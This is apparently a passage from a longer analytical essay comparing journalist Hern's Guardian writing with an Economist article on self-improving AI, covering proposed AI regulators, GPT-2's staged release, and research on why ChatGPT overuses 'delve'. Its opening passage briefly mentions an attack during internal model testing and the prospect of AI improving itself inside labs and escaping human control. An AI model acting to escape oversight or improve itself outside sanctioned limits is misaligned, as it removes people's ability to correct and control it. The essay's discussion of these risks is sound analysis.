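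The proposal is weakest on the two dangers that Hern had been discussing on Babbage. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a review shortly before release would come too late to prevent a similar accident. Recursive self-improvement could also happen largely inside a lab. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before its release, and a company could use a model it never sells to build the next one. Hassabis's plan would encourage frontier labs to keep strong internal security, vet important staff and pay for safety research, but would not require them to. Co-ordinating a slowdown would address self-improvement more directly, if the labs agreed to it and others could check that they had complied.

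Other heads of AI companies proposed different arrangements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply. Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes that the leading figures in AI could monitor one another. Mallaby, who is married to Minton Beddoes, preferred Hassabis's plan as a middle way between Musk's idea and a traditional regulator.

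ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American body. Chinese labs that want American customers would have a reason to submit their models, but a lab that sold only in China could largely ignore the rules. Hassabis hopes the American effort will lead to shared international standards. In April he told Fortune (2026) that the people who make AI shouldn't come only from "20 square miles of the U.S.", so an American regulator is an awkward place to start. Mallaby, in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), thought Europe would have to follow America's lead anyway.

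The main objection is that the biggest labs would write rules that protect them from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Under Hassabis's plan, the big labs would also provide most of the regulator's funding and help design its first tests.

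Hassabis's essay contains a partial reply. Models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, making it harder for labs to influence the tests or train models to pass them. These measures would protect a small company while it remained behind, but would help much less once it caught up, because it would face the full cost of certification just as it became a serious competitor. If an open-weight developer such as Mistral reached the frontier, a regulator worried about removable guardrails might never pass its best model, even if the company could easily afford the tests.

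## How his Guardian commentary differs from The Economist's style

Nobody outside The Economist knows whether Hern wrote its June 2026 article on self-improving AI, so comparing it with his Guardian work means comparing his writing with the newspaper's, and perhaps with another journalist's. Two of his signed Guardian pieces are useful for this comparison: a February 2019 news report about a danger that an AI company had announced, and an April 2024 newsletter about how ChatGPT writes.

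### The model that OpenAI held back

On February 14th 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could write coherent paragraphs, and could answer simple questions about a text, translate and summarise without being trained for those tasks. OpenAI was worried about malicious uses, so it released only a much smaller version.

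Hern (2019) reported the decision the same day in *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release*. The headline ended with "say creators", which made clear that the claim of danger was OpenAI's. The Guardian also tried the model. BetaNews' *Fake news* recounts that GPT-2 wrote a plausible continuation of the first line of "Nineteen Eighty-Four" and invented quotations from politicians when given a news story. The test gave readers some evidence, beyond the company's word, that the model could produce convincing fakes. It couldn't show that anyone would use them, or that keeping the model private would prevent much harm.

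OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November. Anyone can now download far stronger models, and few people would call GPT-2 dangerous today. BetaNews also quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that if you can't anticipate all of a model's abilities, "you have to prod it to see what it can do". He worried about what people might do with the model. Seven years later Clark co-wrote Anthropic's paper on self-improving AI, and by then he also worried that people could lose control of AI systems.

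### The word "delve"

By the spring of 2024 readers had learned to spot words that ChatGPT often used. On April 7th Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them long before ChatGPT existed. On April 16th Hern wrote about the subject in TechScape, the Guardian's technology newsletter, in an edition titled "How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English".

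Hern suggested that AI models picked up "delve" from the workers who help train them. He wrote that AI companies pay people to do this work in countries such as Nigeria, where many people write excellent English and wages are low, and that Nigerians use the word in business English much more than people in England or America do. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, called Hern's explanation "a pretty solid theory".

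The linguist Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes the central passage in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. In it, Hern writes in the first person and refers back to something he said earlier. He calls the chatbot's style "AI-ese" and says the result is a system that "writes slightly like an African". He then calls it "the final indignity" that African English will now sound like AI-ese. He makes this moral judgment in his own voice, without attributing it to a company spokesman or expert.

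Ugwuanyi objects that the phrase shows Hern thinks it is bad for AI to sound African. That seems to be a misreading. "Final" implies earlier indignities, most obviously low pay, and the last is that people who helped train the machines will be mistaken for them. Several Nigerians had made much the same complaint to Graham.

Ugwuanyi's complaint about the facts is stronger. In a large collection of online news, the phrase "delve into" was most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This doesn't quite refute Hern, who was writing about business English and comparing Nigeria with England and America, but it doesn't support him either.

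Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested the theory on another collection, which samples English from many countries. They found no evidence that "delve" and the other words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any national variety. The test was weak, however, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. Before ChatGPT, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words in Ugwuanyi's news data, so a sample of that size might contain the phrase twice or not at all. Hern stated the theory as fact, though nobody had established it then or has since.

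The other half of his theory, that human trainers gave the models these habits, has held up better. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama model, only one of which had been trained on human preferences. They asked both to finish nearly 10,000 summaries of medical papers, and the version trained on human preferences used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often.

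Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people in the global South, 90% of them in Africa, to choose between pairs of summaries. After careless participants were excluded, the remaining 213 chose the version with more of the words the model overuses 52.4% of the time. The preference is slight, but training on many such choices could make a model use those words habitually. The study had no comparison group from rich countries, so Juzek and Ward couldn't tell whether the cause was dialect, age or a tendency to skim unfamiliar text and reward impressive words. The workers' choices may have put "delve" into ChatGPT, as Hern argued, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

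Hern's plain language also blurs the distinction between two stages of training. In the quoted passage, workers give the model examples of inputs and outputs. In Willison's summary of the newsletter, they compare the model's answers and vote for the best. Juzek and Ward list these stages as separate possible causes of the overuse. A newcomer can follow Hern's version easily, but a specialist would want to know which stage he meant.

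### The Economist's rules

The Economist's *Style Guide* (2018) tells writers to get straight into an article without "clearing your throat". It prefers everyday words to jargon, and "boss" or "chief executive" to "CEO". Writers should not boast of a scoop or a correct prediction, or be too chatty, and the guide gives "surprise, surprise" as an example of what irritates readers. When giving opinions, they should persuade with reasoning and evidence and "go easy on the oughts and shoulds".

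Most of Hern's newsletter could stay as it is under these rules. Its vocabulary is already plain, and the guide allows an unusual word or "an occasional exuberance", which would probably cover "AI-ese". Hern would have to drop the "I", because readers of an unsigned article cannot tell who "I" is. An editor might also have asked for evidence that Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do, since the guide warns against simply making assertions.

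The guide is stricter about structure. An Economist article should read like an essay, in which every paragraph follows from the last and removing any sentence would weaken it. A newsletter can move between topics, and the "delve" edition, judging by its web address, also covered AI gadgets, including a wearable called the Humane AI Pin.

These rules may have changed in detail since Hern arrived. Lane Greene, who helped with the 2018 edition, wrote a newer guide, *Writing with Style* (2023). According to the 2018 edition, scrupulous writers will find that their copy "is edited only lightly". If that is true, an unsigned article may keep more of its writer's own prose than the paper's talk of a hive mind suggests.

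The June article mostly follows the guide. The writer begins with Anthropic's share sale before turning to Claude's part in building its own successor, introduces facts as the story needs them, and uses language about as plain as Hern's. The clearest difference from the newsletter is that the article isn't written in an individual's voice. The newsletter's readers knew who was making a surprising claim about Nigerian English and could decide how far to trust him, whereas the June article's readers have only the paper's reputation to judge by.

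The June article also relies more on a company's evidence than the 2019 report did. In 2019 the Guardian could type a sentence into GPT-2 and print the output. Reporters can't independently check what share of Anthropic's code Claude writes, because the code is private and Anthropic calculates the figure.

### Two headlines for one article

The Economist ran the June article under two headlines, one about whether AI would soon escape human control and one about how AI had got better at building itself.

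The question is about future danger, and it encourages readers to treat every figure in the article as a step towards losing control. The question mark lets the paper raise that possibility without asserting it. The other headline presents the article as an explanation of past progress, so a reader could finish it without feeling much alarm. That headline is also closer to the evidence, because Claude's growing share of the code shows that AI has become better at helping to build AI, but not that people are about to lose control of it.

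The headline and web address of Hern's 2019 report differ in a similar way. The headline is about danger, while the web address describes an Elon Musk-backed AI that writes convincing news fiction. In both pairs, one version is about what the technology can do and the other is about what somebody fears. Editors often write headlines, so neither pair is good evidence of what the reporter thought.

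### House style, a new subject or a change of mind

House style best explains why Hern's Economist pieces lack "I" and asides. If so, both should reappear when he speaks for himself, and to some extent they do. *The ultimate AI explainer*, written by a listener, describes him as "a human who writes about AI, not an AI writer". It puts the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests that someone made the joke on air. Oh God, What Now? used a version of it to advertise the episode, so the joke may be the hosts' rather than Hern's.

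A better example is Hern's remark about Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people. According to the listener's post, when someone brought up those laws, Hern replied that Asimov's robot books were all about how apparently helpful laws caused disasters. Another forum member disagreed, saying the stories were about clever people who worked out what had gone wrong and usually fixed it. Like the "delve" theory, Hern's remark is quick, memorable and a little too sweeping, and an Economist editor might have changed "all" to "many".

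A piece's style depends on its format as well as the newspaper. Guardian news reports are usually impersonal too, and the 2019 report is a fairer match for the June article than the newsletter is. A reader who compared only the newsletter with the June article would wrongly attribute to The Economist a difference that already existed between the Guardian's newsletters and its news reports.

Advances in the technology, rather than house style, can explain why the subject moved from fake news and odd vocabulary to machines that build their successors. In a history of its work, Anthropic says that until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents much as people at any other technology company did. For the next two years they used chatbots to produce short pieces of code, which they copied into their files. Agents that could write and edit whole files came only in 2025. Most of the evidence in the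 June article did not exist when Hern wrote about "delve" in April 2024.

A change in Hern's own views is the hardest of the three to test, because he is not known to have answered the same question before and after the move. The 2019 claim that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release was OpenAI's, and the hopes for self-training models that he described in 2025 were investors'. The Asimov remark is his own, and suggests that he doubts a few simple rules could make AI safe. But it is second-hand and about fiction, and there is no earlier statement to compare it with.

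There is slightly better evidence that he has stayed interested in what happens to workers, a natural concern for a former economics reporter. In the newsletter he wrote about people who earn little for teaching machines to write, and in the 2025 interview he wondered who would still pay journalists a full salary.

With so few texts, even explanations that fit well remain guesses. The newspaper, format, date and possibly the writer all change between the newsletter and the June article, so nobody can say how much of the difference each caused. Nobody can identify the June article's writer from its prose either, because the whole newsroom follows the same advice about short words and quick openings. A special report by Hern would be a much better test, because The Economist would print his name on it and he would still have to follow the house rules.
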